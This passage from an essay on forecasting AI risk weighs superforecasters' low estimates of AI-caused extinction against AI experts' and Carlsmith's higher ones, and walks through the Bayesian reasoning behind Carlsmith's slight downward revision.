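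Lifland doubts that the title of superforecaster is very selective. Only a small group of people make the hundred or so forecasts needed to qualify on Good Judgment's public site, and he guesses that 30–60% of full-time AI safety workers could earn the title if they put in the time. He also thinks that whether superforecasters or experts predict better depends more on how specialised and complex the subject is than on the time horizon, though people say superforecasters are good at short-term questions and experts at long-term ones. Chess players predict the best move better than superforecasters do, and grantmakers probably judge better which grants will work. Superforecasters are strongest on geopolitics. Lifland is unsure where long-term questions about AI fall between geopolitics and chess.

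Lifland's test probably gives different results for different premises of Carlsmith's argument. Alignment Difficulty is a technical question, on which a researcher should have the advantage. Disempowerment depends heavily on how states respond to a crisis, which is much closer to what superforecasters usually predict. By that test, the panel may deserve more weight on Disempowerment, the premise where it disagrees most with Carlsmith, although no state has faced a crisis of this kind.

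Another critic, who had worked at Metaculus, said that professional forecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them. That may be true of many forecasters, but it fits Good Judgment's panel less well, because its members had a long report to review and most published written comments on it.

Those who would still give the superforecasters some deference reply that nobody has a proven record on the whole question. Predicting what happens with AI requires judging technology, regulation and how quickly people adopt new tools, and an "expert" may just be someone with strong opinions about one of these. One defender proposed starting from the superforecasters' figures and then moving towards those of people who have predicted AI better. He accepted that the superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks justify some adjustment, but thought that knowing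 how quickly models master a test does little to help predict catastrophe. He also warned people not to give their own opinion more weight just because there are no clear experts.

The tournament's figures allow a crude estimate of how far the superforecasters' record on AI should move a reader towards the experts' view. A reader who at first trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and the AI experts' 3% equally would estimate 1.7%, the average of the two. If the results of the four AI questions favour the experts by 3 to 1, the weighted average rises to 2.3%. At 65 to 1, it rises to almost 3%. Even the harshest reading of the superforecasters' record does not quite double the reader's estimate, because the experts gave only 3%. The calculation also assumes that the group that was right about AI benchmarks is equally likely to be right about extinction, and the tournament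 found no sign of such a link.

A reader can reach Larsen's conclusion only by giving the superforecasters no weight, even at the start. The defender objected that this is partly circular, since Larsen uses his own views about AI to decide whose reasoning is good. Larsen answered that everyone has to judge arguments for themselves, and that he was only explaining why one possible reason to defer does not apply here. His answer is sound, but people who judge arguments this way will tend to count as experts those who agree with them.

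Superforecasters' past accuracy may also be a weaker guide here because they earned their title mainly on ordinary forecasting questions, while five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional. Scott Alexander raises the same doubt about AI systems in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). He asks whether systems that now match the best humans on ordinary questions will do as well on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

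### Carlsmith's downward revision

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly after seeing the panel's figures. He was unsure how far to defer to the numbers when the written arguments had not persuaded him, especially on long-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think AI is less dangerous than he does, so learning that superforecasters were among them was only partly new information.

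Carlsmith moved at all because he recognised that high figures from the superforecasters would have made him more confident. Under Bayesian reasoning, if one possible result of a survey would make someone more worried, the opposite result has to make them less worried. Otherwise, before seeing any results, they could expect the survey to make them more worried, and they should already be more worried.

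Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and expects, with 80% confidence, that a panel will give a lower figure than theirs. If a higher figure would raise their estimate to 14%, then a lower one should reduce it to 9%, because

80% × 9% + 20% × 14% = 10%.

These numbers are invented, but Carlsmith's position was similar. He had not written down a prediction, but he thought he would have expected the panel's probabilities to be lower than his. The more strongly he expected that, the less the result should have changed his own estimates.

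Besides the panel, he had other outside evidence that made him a little more sceptical of his own reasoning. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had also given low figures, and investors in financial markets and academic economists seemed to expect explosive economic growth from AI less strongly than he did.

Carlsmith did not say how far his estimate had fallen. His last published overall figure appears to be the "above 10%" of May 2022, which predates the panel's first answers. When he revised the online report in August 2024, he corrected a typo and some links but left that figure in place.
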